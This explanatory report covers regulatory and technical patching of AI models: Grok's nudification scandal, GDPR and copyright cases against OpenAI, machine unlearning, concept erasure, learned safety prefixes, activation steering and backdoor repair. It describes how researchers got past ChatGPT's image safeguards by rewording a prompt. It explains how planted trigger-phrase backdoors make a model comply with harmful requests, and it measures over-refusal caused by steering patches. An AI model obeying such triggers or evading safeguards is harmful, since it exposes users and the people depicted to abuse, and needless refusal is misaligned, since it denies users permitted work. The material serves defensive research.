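Britain puts more weight on prevention. Platforms must take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. In September 2026, Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. These duties still fall on the services that spread the images.

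The EU's new ban is different because it applies to the AI system. It took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against making such material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. A filter could meet that requirement without changes to the model's weights, but it would have to work in the private chatbot as well as in public.

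| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Covered platforms | Remove reported intimate images and known identical copies | Within 48 hours of a valid request |
| UK Online Safety Act | Regulated online services, including X | Reduce the risk of illegal content and take it down | Swiftly once aware of it |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | Assess and reduce risks from their services | Annual risk reports |
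| EU AI Act ban | Providers of AI systems | Have adequate safeguards against making the images | Before offering the system in the EU |

Even the EU ban might not cover everything Grok did in January. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) describes it as covering child sexual abuse material and non-consensual images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts or sexually explicit acts. A picture of a colleague in a bikini may fall outside that description, however humiliating. Enforcement is also uneven. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework. Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the old ones. But the old ones mostly regulate platforms, and they can fail to cover a chatbot that shows its pictures to one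 user at a time.

### ChatGPT's image safeguards in June 2026

OpenAI had a similar but smaller problem five months later. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which carries a BBC report of June 18, describes how the British security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to make such images by slightly changing a popular joke prompt. Unlike Grok's users in January, the researchers had to get around safeguards that would normally block such requests. OpenAI's image system checks both uploaded pictures and the images it produces. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* reports that the company added protections for the new model because its greater realism could otherwise allow more convincing deepfakes.

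The researchers had reported the problem to OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply, according to MyJoyOnline, which also ran the BBC's story. They believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but that the block was easy to get around. OpenAI took further action soon after the BBC contacted it, weeks after the researchers' first report.

OpenAI's fix was also incomplete. The researchers said that small changes to the wording could still produce disturbing images after OpenAI added its new safeguards, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). Because Grok's January patch failed when users moved to another surface and OpenAI's failed when they changed the prompt, a retest has to vary both. Neither company has published success rates for misuse attempts before and after its fix, and Mindgard's findings do not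 show how often the remaining methods worked, so it is impossible to say which patch prevented the larger share of misuse.

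## Removing a name or a song: privacy complaints and copyright rulings against OpenAI

The complaints about Grok concerned a whole class of pictures, but a legal demand can be as narrow as one fact about one man, or the words of nine songs. Even when a company knows exactly what has to go, patching the model may be hard. The company can suppress an output by keeping users from seeing it, usually with a filter, or remove the information by changing the weights so that the model no longer holds it. OpenAI can suppress a name with a simple filter, but it has told a German court that current research offers no way to make a trained model unlearn one particular item.

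### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate. It also lets people see the data a company holds on them and have false data corrected or erased. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, describes a public figure who tried to use these rights because ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for him. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying that this was not possible. It could block prompts that contained his name, but that would also hide everything else about him. In April 2024 noyb took his case to Austria's data protection authority.

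A language model has no separate entry for his birth date that someone could correct, as a database does. Still, OpenAI seems to have options besides leaving the date wrong and blocking everything about him. It could try an output filter that blocks a response only when it gives his name with a wrong birth date. The filter would miss some cases, because it would also have to catch indirect statements such as "he turned fifty last spring", but people could still read about his career.

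The second complaint concerned a much more serious error. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. noyb complained to the Norwegian authority in March 2025 and asked it to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model.

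By then ChatGPT had stopped telling the story. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes OpenAI's reply that the complaint concerned a version that had since gained online search. With search, the model can read current web pages before it answers, which can correct a false statement without changing the weights. The correction presumably depends on the search running and finding something useful.

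noyb objects that the false data may still be inside the system, that the GDPR covers internal data as much as published data, and that Holmen can be certain of erasure only if OpenAI retrains the entire model. The objection about internal data is reasonable for the birthday, which the model may have picked up from a web page. It is weaker for the murders, because there was probably no document accusing Holmen that OpenAI could delete. The model more likely combined a few true details with the usual pattern of a crime report. A new model trained without any page about Holmen would know less about him and could still invent something. Retraining would be more useful against another risk that noyb mentions, which is that OpenAI by default trains on users' conversations, so the invented story could have become training data later.

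### The names that ended a conversation

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT showed an error message and ended the chat if they typed "David Mayer", "Jonathan Zittrain" or "Jonathan Turley" anywhere in a prompt, 404 Media reported. The same happened when someone asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That prompt doesn't contain the name, so a name filter must also have been checking what the model wrote.

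Some of the names had an obvious legal history. Turley, a law professor, had written in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, said he had filed a GDPR erasure request, although ZME Science cautions that nobody had confirmed a link between such requests and the filter. OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that OpenAI quietly unblocked that name and left several others blocked.

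This kind of filter can't distinguish between people with the same name. If 1,000 people share a name and come up in conversation equally often, and OpenAI blocks the name at one person's request, 99.9% of the blocked conversations are about someone else. An article in the AI Incident Database points out that people called David Mayer would find ChatGPT much harder to use, and mentions a teacher with a student of that name. A namesake who asks ChatGPT to improve a CV gets an unexplained error message, so they don't know whom to ask for an exception.

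The filter also let strangers interfere with ChatGPT. Someone could put a blocked name in the text of a web page to stop ChatGPT from processing it, or hide the name in barely legible type in a picture. A user who uploads the picture may never notice why the chat ended. OpenAI could reduce both problems by blocking the false accusation instead of the name. A classifier that looks for "Jonathan Turley" together with a claim of harassment would still let ChatGPT discuss his namesakes and most of his publications. It would take longer to build and would sometimes fail, whereas the simpler filter blocks the name very reliably.

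### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken", and largely won on November 11, 2025. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) published the decision as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) ("unlawful reproduction through memorisation of works in and by an AI language model").

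Neither side disputed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers switched off web search and asked simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were and how its chorus went. The answers contained long, recognisable passages, often mixed with invented lines. OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked these answers. It submitted a riddle to show how easily a user can do that, made up of 13 small questions whose combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, because GEMA's own questions were nothing like it. Given the length of the lyrics, they ruled out coincidence and concluded that the models had memorised them.

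OpenAI's main defence was that its models store no texts, only parameters that reflect patterns in all the training data, and that nobody can identify the part that holds a particular song. The court considered this irrelevant. Under German and EU copyright law, a copy can take any form as long as someone can perceive the work from it, with a machine if necessary. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of the music and is still a copy, and to a type of JPEG image that spreads its information across the file. They also held that the exception for text and data mining covers copies made to prepare the training data, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model.

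The court then barred OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics inside its language models, as the company did in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A separate prohibition covers reproducing the lyrics or making them available in the chatbot's answers. Each violation can cost OpenAI up to €250,000. The company must also disclose how far it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and pay damages that the court has yet to set. The judges rejected another claim, closer to Holmen's, that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights.

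An output filter could satisfy the prohibition on answers, but it would have to be fairly sensitive. In one case the court found infringement in four lines totalling 15 words. In another, the chatbot repeated a chorus three times and spelled one word differently each time, which would defeat a search for the exact text. Altered lyrics also infringe if the original is recognisable. But the filter should not block a reviewer who discusses a single line. The court accepted that responsibility for an answer could pass to a user who deliberately provokes it, so a filter that stops plain requests but fails against an elaborate riddle might be good enough.

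No filter can satisfy the prohibition on copies in the model, because filtering leaves the copies there. OpenAI asked for at least six months to comply, saying it needed that time to train a new model. The court refused, reasoning that OpenAI had known about the problem since GEMA's warning letter of November 6, 2024, and could have trained a new model since then. OpenAI could instead buy a licence, which in practice may be the fastest patch because it makes the copy legal without changing the model's weights.

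### The appeal and the ruling against Suno

OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) still described the case as under appeal on August 19, 2026. In the meantime, GEMA could ask for provisional enforcement of the two prohibitions if it deposited €200,000 as security for each.

The same Munich court repeated its reasoning on July 31, 2026, in a case about melodies instead of lyrics. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026), the music generator Suno had memorised well-known songs, and the court ordered it not to store them in its models, train on them or produce infringing adaptations. The court also forbade Suno to offer in Germany a model trained on the songs, which could close a loophole in the earlier order. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reads that order as covering storage on infrastructure located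 in Germany. If that is right, OpenAI might comply by moving the model to servers abroad, whereas a ban on offering the model would apply wherever the servers were.

Other courts may not agree that a model contains copies. *The Freelance's German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright (2026)*, from a British journalists' union, notes that the Suno ruling directly contradicts a UK court's decision in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI. The question of memorisation is also before the EU's Court of Justice, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, and that court's answer would bind the German judges. If that court accepts the Munich view, companies will need a way to take works out of the weights. Otherwise, they could meet most copyright demands of this kind with filters.

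### Exact and approximate unlearning

Researchers call this machine unlearning. One exact method is to delete everything that has to be forgotten from the original training data and train a new model from the beginning on the rest. Any other method counts as exact if the models it produces are statistically indistinguishable from models trained that way.

For a large language model, this means repeating the most expensive stage of development for every successful complaint, or collecting complaints until the next model. Deleting everything is also harder than it sounds, because a hit song's words appear on lyrics sites and in forum posts, karaoke files and translations, and OpenAI would have to find nearly every instance.

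Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and fine-tunes it. Engineers prepare a "forget" set, such as the nine lyrics, and a "keep" set of ordinary text. A typical method then adjusts the weights, written θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = L_keep(θ) − λ · L_forget(θ)

L_keep and L_forget are the model's average losses on the two sets. The loss for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next word, so it is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is small. Ordinary training reduces the loss. The minus sign reverses this for the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting the lyrics while it continues to train on the keep set. The number λ sets how strongly training raises the loss on the forget set. If λ is too large, the model starts to write nonsense, because nothing limits how large that loss can grow.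 Later methods restrain this growth.

A model can score low on the forget set and still retain the lyrics. GEMA argued that for memorised text the model often gives each correct word a probability close to 100%. If each word of a 25-word chorus has a probability of 98%, the model reproduces the whole chorus in about 60% of attempts (0.98²⁵). If unlearning cuts each probability to 51%, the chance of a perfect chorus drops to about one in 20 million, and a test that samples a few thousand answers will almost certainly not produce one. But the correct word is still the most likely one at every step, so a developer who sets the model to always choose the most likely word, as some interfaces allow, would get the complete chorus back.

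### How well the forgetting lasts

Further training is a harder test, and approximate unlearning has mostly done badly on it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and tested them only on the rest, which could not be inferred from the fine-tuning data. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, which is strong evidence that the information was still in the weights.

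Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits to run it more cheaply, and this can undo unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that models unlearned with methods meant to preserve their general abilities kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, but 83% after rounding to four bits per weight. This is probably because such methods change each weight so little that it often rounds to the same value as before.

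In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) undid the best unlearning methods they tested within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Their experiments mostly involved dangerous knowledge or general facts, so the figures might differ for song lyrics. The results also matter less for a model that the public cannot fine-tune. But OpenAI keeps training its models after release, and an update meant to improve German poetry could bring back lyrics that an earlier patch had hidden.

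Leaving the data out from the start works much better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models on data from which they had filtered text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text. As a compromise, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first unlearned the material approximately, then damaged a copy of the model with random noise and trained it to imitate the unlearned one. In small artificial tasks, the copy resisted relearning as well as a fully retrained model, using 60–80% of the computing. If the same held for OpenAI's six months of training, and time fell in proportion, the job would still take between three and a half and five months, which is too long for a rapid patch.

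### Why removal may not stop the output

Even perfect removal would not give every claimant what they want. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo, Bogen and colleagues, 2024) argues that lawyers and engineers often confuse removing information from a model with controlling what the model produces. A model can generate something close to a deleted text from related material that remains. It can also use whatever a user pastes in or a search returns. The models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, for example, could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

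Neither removal nor suppression is enough alone. If OpenAI retrained its model without the nine songs, ChatGPT could still find one online and print it, which would break the court's rule about outputs. Filtering only the outputs would break the rule about the model. Cooper and his colleagues conclude that unlearning is not a general solution for controlling generative models. Cooper also co-wrote one of the papers on memorisation that the Munich judges relied on. The conclusion seems right for Holmen's case in particular, because the harmful statement may never have been in the data. It is a weaker objection to GEMA's demand about the weights, which does not depend on what users see.

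### Erasing concepts from image models

With image models, people often want to remove something broader than a single work, such as nudity or a living artist's style. No list of training pictures defines such a concept, so engineers usually start from the word for it. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) described a way to do this in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. The researchers compared what the model would do at each step with and without the word in the prompt. The difference gives the direction towards the concept, and they fine-tuned the model to move in the opposite direction whenever the word appeared. This method needs no new pictures and much less computing than training a model from scratch.

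An image model can often still draw a concept that has supposedly been erased from it. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods* (2023), Pham, Marshall and colleagues searched for artificial "words", strings of numbers placed where a word would normally go, that made several such models produce the erased concepts again. They did not change the models' weights, so the models must have kept the ability to draw those concepts. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), by Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, reports that erased concepts can also return after fine-tuning on unrelated pictures, when nobody is trying to revive them.

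Concept erasure could still have helped with Grok in January 2026, because it would have applied to both the private chatbot and the public account. But erasing a particular woman's face would not have helped, since users uploaded her photograph themselves. xAI would have had to erase nudity or sexual poses in general, and might have lost some of the model's ability to produce medical illustrations and life drawings.

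### Matching the patch to the duty

| Legal demand | Output filter | Approximate unlearning | Retraining without the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a false statement about a person | Works if it catches paraphrases | May help, but the model can invent a new one | Not enough by itself |
| Correct or erase personal data in the model | Disputed | Doubtful | Best available answer, if the data was in the training set |
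| Stop showing song lyrics | Works if it catches partial and altered text | Helps against plain requests | Helps, unless a search finds the lyrics |
| Stop keeping lyrics in the model | Does not comply | Doubtful | Complies if no copies were missed |

Regulators disagree about whether a language model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that it does not, so people can exercise their data rights over a chatbot's output but not over the model. On that view, a good filter is enough. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said in December 2024 that authorities must judge case by case whether a model contains personal data, and that in serious cases they may order a company to erase the model. Removal deadlines such as the 48 hours for intimate images don't raise this question, because they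 apply to published copies and not to model weights.

Anyone can check whether a filter works by asking plain questions, as GEMA's lawyers did, but checking the weights from outside is much harder. The court described a partial method, measuring how certain the model is of each word, and OpenAI's developer interface can report such probabilities. But even if the probabilities are low, further training could still bring the text back. Holmen has even less information to work with, because he doesn't know what OpenAI holds about him. The Munich court also put some of the material under secrecy orders, which GEMA asked it to lift. To find out whether OpenAI had removed the nine songs, a judge would need to appoint an expert with access to the model, who could fine-tune a copy on other German lyrics and see whether the nine songs returned.

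## Small repairs inside the model: learned prefixes and activation changes

Approximate unlearning adjusts weights throughout a model, and later training can reverse it. Researchers have also tried much smaller repairs, such as putting a learned prefix in front of every request, altering the model's activations, or briefly retraining the weights on examples built from a single reported failure. Some take minutes or a couple of hours of computing, which is fast enough for an emergency, but it is less clear that they change only the intended behavior.

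### A prefix made of numbers

A language model converts each token into an embedding, which for Llama-2-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. It converts a system prompt the same way, so whoever writes the prompt can only use embeddings that belong to real tokens. Arif and colleagues remove that limit by setting the numbers through training. Their patch is a prefix of 50 embeddings that need not match any real tokens, and software places it before the embeddings of every request. The model's weights stay the same, so an engineer can undo the patch by leaving out the prefix.

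The patch consists of 50 lists of 4,096 numbers, or 204,800 numbers in total. This is equivalent to 0.003% of Llama-2-7B's roughly 6.7 billion weights, which matches the paper's figure. The patch file is 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the model. The numbers alone would fit in less than 1 MB, so the file presumably contains other material too.

### Learning from a safer model

Training the prefix requires a reference model that already behaves better. For toxicity, the researchers used public versions of the same models, which other researchers had fine-tuned to be less toxic. These stood in for a vendor's next major release, although a real successor would differ in many other ways.

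Given a prompt x, the reference model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Call this set of probabilities π′(· | x), and call the old model's probabilities with the prefix π(· | P, x). The ideal prefix P* brings the two as close together as possible, averaged over the training prompts:

P* = argmin_P E_x [ KL( π′(· | x) ‖ π(· | P, x) ) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows when the old model gives a low probability to something the reference model would probably write. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, "Sorry" and "Sure". If the reference model gives them 90% and 10% and the old model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 1.76. A prefix that moves the old model to 80% and 20% reduces the divergence to 0.04.

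The researchers would need the reference model's probabilities to calculate this exactly, but many commercial services don't provide them. They therefore use only the model's written answers and train the prefix in two stages.

In supervised fine-tuning, the prefix learns to make the old model reproduce the reference model's answer y*, token by token:

L_SFT(P) = − Σ log π(y*ₜ | P, x, y*₍before t₎)

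The sum covers every token of every training answer. The researchers start from the embeddings of a short written instruction telling the model to respond safely. In their toxicity test, 82% of prompts produced no toxic answer with this start, compared with 34% with a random start.

The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer y⁺ comes from the reference model and the rejected answer y⁻ from the old one. Training minimises the average of this loss:

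L_DPO(P) = − log σ( β [ log( π_P(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π_P(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here π_P is the old model with the prefix and π₀ is the old model without it. The expression in square brackets grows when the prefix makes the safe answer more likely and the unsafe one less likely. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the effect. The researchers discarded pairs with little contrast. For toxicity, they kept a pair only if the safe answer scored at most 0.5 on an automatically computed scale from 0 to 1 and the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.3.

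Neither stage worked well alone. After supervised fine-tuning, the patched model favoured the safe answer in about half the pairs, no better than chance. DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

Training the patch took about 1.7 hours of GPU time, compared with 96 for the reference model. Making the patch requires a safer reference model, so a company without one must either train it too or use a model from another family. For Llama-2, the patch worked better when the safe answers came from Aya-23, another developer's model, than when they came from Llama-2's own detoxified version.

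### Results for toxicity, bias and refusal

For toxicity, the researchers chose prompts that tend to provoke offensive text and generated 25 answers to each. The table gives the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic answer:

| Model | No patch | Written instruction | Learned prefix | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
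| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The prefix did far better than a written request for safe responses, and on two of the three models it beat the reference model it had learned from. It could do so because the DPO stage used the least toxic of the reference model's 25 answers to each prompt. The patched models wrote less fluently than the reference models, especially Llama-3.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, a toxicity prefix on Llama-2 leaves 18.3% of prompts with a toxic answer in one result and 43% in another. The 18.3% comes from a test with five answers per prompt, yet it is higher than the figure from a test with 25, when it should be lower. All three results are large improvements on the unpatched model, but they differ too much to support a precise claim.

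For gender bias, the researchers used prompts about people's work and interests. Before the patch, 29% to 33% of the generated sentences contained a gendered word such as "he" or "her", and afterwards at most 1% did. They also measured how unevenly the model divided its probabilities between male and female words, even when it wrote neither. The patch for the largest model, Vicuna-13B, mostly taught it to avoid gendered words, since this imbalance fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, while the reference model reached 0.14.

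The sample answers suggest that patching also makes the model's descriptions more generic. When the researchers gave a patched Vicuna-7B separate prompts about a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting, it described both as outgoing and eager to learn, in almost identical words. A model can get an excellent score on this test by writing the same bland description of everyone.

To test the prefix on harmful requests, the researchers first fine-tuned three open models on ordinary instructions, which made them too compliant. These models gave unsafe answers to 68% to 70% of 320 harmful requests. The prefix reduced the rate to zero, the same as for the reference models, while a written instruction left it between 28% and 57%. The prefix also blocked every attack from three automated jailbreak methods that had always worked without it. However, one of these methods had only five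 attempts per request, so an attacker who made more attempts might still succeed.

The researchers report these seemingly perfect results without saying how often the patched models refused harmless requests. They checked general knowledge only for the toxicity patch, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Llama-2 and Llama-3 lost less than one percentage point, while Aya-23 fell from 49.4% to 44.0%.

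The researchers also compared the prefix with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights inside the model's layers. LoRA reduced toxicity slightly more, by 73% instead of 69%, but needed about 200 times as many trained numbers. It also slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix. A company that hosts its own model can usually avoid the slowdown by merging the LoRA weights into the original ones. The prefix is therefore most attractive for customers who run their own copies and want a small update that they can remove, although customers who want the unsafe behaviour can remove it too.

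### Adding a direction to the activations

A prefix influences the activations indirectly, through the input. Engineers can also change them directly while the model runs. This usually starts with a comparison of the activations when a model refuses and when it complies. The difference gives a direction r, a list of numbers that points from compliance towards refusal. At chosen layers, software then replaces the activations h with

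h′ = h + αr

where α sets the strength. To take a direction out instead, software subtracts the part of h that lies along it. If r has length 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (h · r)r

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. If h is (2, 1), r is (0, 1) and α is 3, adding the direction gives (2, 4) and removing it gives (2, 0). Neither change affects the first number, which might represent the subject of the request.

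Researchers usually call this activation steering. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), which uses it as a repair, calls it activation patching. Adding the refusal direction can stop a jailbreak, but it can also make the model refuse innocent requests. *PatchBench* compares four methods of dealing with this problem.

Activation Steering (AST) makes no attempt to avoid it and adds the same direction to every request. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) adds it only when the activations resemble those that harmful prompts produce:

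h′ = h + α · g(h) · r

CAST's gate g(h) is 1 if the resemblance passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. It therefore works much like an input filter, with the same tradeoff between missed attacks and false positives.

AlphaSteer calculates the change from the activations instead of using an on–off gate. The new activations are h′ = h + λΔh, where λ is the strength and Δ is a learned matrix. Training makes Δh close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. AdaSteer uses two directions, one that pushes the model towards refusal and another that pulls it back when a request looks harmless. It calculates the strength of both for each request.

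### PatchBench and the neighbours of a jailbreak

Many jailbreak tests consist only of harmful prompts, and a given model may already refuse some of them. To find failures that needed repair, Canesse and colleagues started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets. After removing unsuitable prompts, they tested eight open models on the remaining 15,314. A classifier picked out 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked. Another language model ranked these by comparing them in pairs, and the researchers then read the top 200 for each model and kept 50. This left 400 confirmed failures, mostly about weapons and cybercrime.

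For each failure, a language model writes 29 similar prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, and misspelled versions. The other ten are harmless requests, five with the same structure as the original prompt and five that reuse its dangerous words. In the doctor's note example, a harmful variant might ask for the forged note in French. A harmless prompt with the same structure might ask for a thank-you letter as a prop for a play, and one with the same words might ask what employers can require in a doctor's note.

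The researchers tested the four methods on one small model each from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral. Averaged over these models, the results were:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 30.4% | 1.6% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 10.3% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 16.9% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 19.7% |
| AST | 90.2% | 48.5% |

AST stopped more harmful prompts than any other method but also refused almost half the harmless ones. CAST stopped fewer harmful prompts than AlphaSteer and refused more harmless ones, so a gate is not necessarily more precise than a calculated change. The unpatched models also refused about 30% of the harmful prompts, because rewording a successful jailbreak can make it fail. A company that tests a patch on paraphrases should therefore test the unpatched model on them too, or it may credit the patch with refusals that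 would have happened anyway.

The damage did not always show up in a general test. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 percentage points, but the share of similar harmless prompts that the model answered fell by 26.3 points. On Mistral-7B, AdaSteer lowered the share of harmless prompts answered by only 3.2 points, but the MMLU score fell by 11.9. Engineers need both tests because each can miss damage that the other detects.

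The kind of mistake also varied. Llama-3.1-8B with AlphaSteer rarely refused prompts because of dangerous words, but it often refused harmless prompts structured like a jailbreak. A model patched this way might discuss doctor's notes but refuse to write the thank-you letter for the play.

On the much larger Llama-4-Scout, the results were almost the reverse. AST refused only 5.5% of the harmless prompts, while AlphaSteer refused 25.2%. But AST also stopped fewer harmful prompts, 62.5% against 79.7%. A company therefore can't assume that a method will have the same side effects on a large model as on a small one.

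The harmless prompts are deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see fewer mistaken refusals than the table shows. But the researchers tuned each patch's strength on separate prompts of the same types as the test prompts. A company in a hurry might not have such well-matched examples and could get worse results.

PatchBench also provides less evidence about single repairs than its name implies. The researchers gave each model one general patch per method, rather than a separate patch for each of the 50 failures. Every method except AST used about 1,500 harmful prompts to build each patch. The results are good evidence about the side effects of making a model refuse more in general. A patch built from one jailbreak might be more precise, or might fail on more variants.

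### One report from a backdoored model

Repairing a model from a single report is especially hard if someone has planted a backdoor in it. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind of backdoor that an attacker plants by slipping examples into a company's fine-tuning data. The resulting model complies with almost any harmful request that contains a secret trigger, such as "Current year: 2026", but refuses other harmful requests as usual.

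Suppose a user types "Current year: 2026" and asks for a forged doctor's note, receives one, and reports it. The company doesn't know that the phrase triggered the model's compliance. The obvious repair, fine-tuning the model to refuse requests for forged notes, teaches it very little because it already refuses them when the phrase is missing. An attacker who adds the phrase to a request for a forged bank statement will still get one.

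Patcher first looks for the trigger. It takes the reported prompt and the unsafe answer, and calculates how much a small change to each token's embedding eᵢ would affect the probability of that answer:

Sᵢ = ‖ ∂L / ∂eᵢ ‖, where L = − Σ log p(rⱼ | x, r₍before j₎)

Here x is the prompt, rⱼ is the jth token of the unsafe answer, and the double bars give the length of the resulting vector. Tokens in the trigger should have unusually high scores, since the attacker trained the model to respond to them. The method splits the tokens into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. In the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B, it found at least 90% of the trigger tokens on average, and between 9% and 19% of the tokens it selected were not part of the trigger.

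Next, Patcher inserts the suspected trigger at random places in 150 other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them, along with the same requests without the trigger. The loss has three parts:

L(θ) = L_refuse(θ) + L_KL-harm(θ) + L_KL-safe(θ)

The first part rewards refusals. The other two use the same divergence as the learned prefix, but to keep the new model close to the old one on harmful requests without the trigger and on 150 harmless requests. This limits damage to the model's existing defences and ordinary work.

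Gao and colleagues tested five kinds of backdoor on Llama, with four ordinary tasks. Before repair, the trigger worked in 91% to 99% of attempts. After repair with Patcher, it worked in at most 5%, and accuracy on the ordinary tasks fell by no more than 5 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reported request left the trigger working in 78% to 99% of attempts.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, because the researchers removed the trigger from the reported prompt before training on it. A better test is to remove parts of Patcher itself. When the researchers trained on all 150 harmful requests but left out the copies with the trigger, the trigger still worked in 88% to 96% of attempts, so more harmful requests don't help much if none contains the cause of the failure. When they kept the triggered copies but dropped the two parts that limit how much the model changes,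 the backdoor almost disappeared, but accuracy on a task with two possible answers fell to 49%, about the same as guessing.

Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the model against other attacks. Before repair, an automated jailbreak called AutoDAN succeeded in 12% of attempts without using the backdoor. The rate was 19% after fine-tuning and 11% after repair with Patcher instead. A company that retested only the reported prompt would miss the increase caused by fine-tuning.

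Gao and colleagues also tested Arif and colleagues' learned prefix. With the prefix in place, the trigger still worked in at least 90% of attempts for four of the five kinds of backdoor on Llama. For the fifth, it worked in 20% to 90% of attempts, depending on the ordinary task. The prefix was not designed for backdoors, but these results are a reason not to use it when the cause of a model's failure is unknown.

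Patcher took 282 seconds for one repair of Llama on a machine with four high-end processors, and about 23 minutes for a repair of a model with 32 billion parameters. It needs full access to the weights, and it may fail if the attacker controls the training process and can plant a backdoor without trigger words.

The software also divides the tokens into two groups every time, so it will flag a suspected trigger even if there is no backdoor. For the doctor's note, it might flag the words about a play. In the tests on a clean Llama, the repair lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, which suggests that a mistaken diagnosis does little general harm. But those tests don't show whether the model would start to treat harmless requests that mention a play as suspicious.

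### Editing a fact directly

Direct weight editing tries to change one piece of knowledge without a full round of training. ROME looks for the middle layers that matter most when the model recalls a fact. It then changes one table of weights W to W + uvᵀ, where v is a list of numbers that responds to the subject, such as a person's name, and u supplies the new information. MEND trains a small helper network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning step into a more local change. These methods are much better suited to correcting a wrong birth date than to fixing a jailbreak, because with a birth date the engineer knows both the subject and the correct answer. In Gao and colleagues' tests on Llama, the trigger still worked in at least 91% of attempts after either kind of edit. The researchers did not test factual corrections, so this result is weak evidence about them. Even a successful correction would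 not meet a demand for erasure, which raises the problems of unlearning.

### Several patches at once

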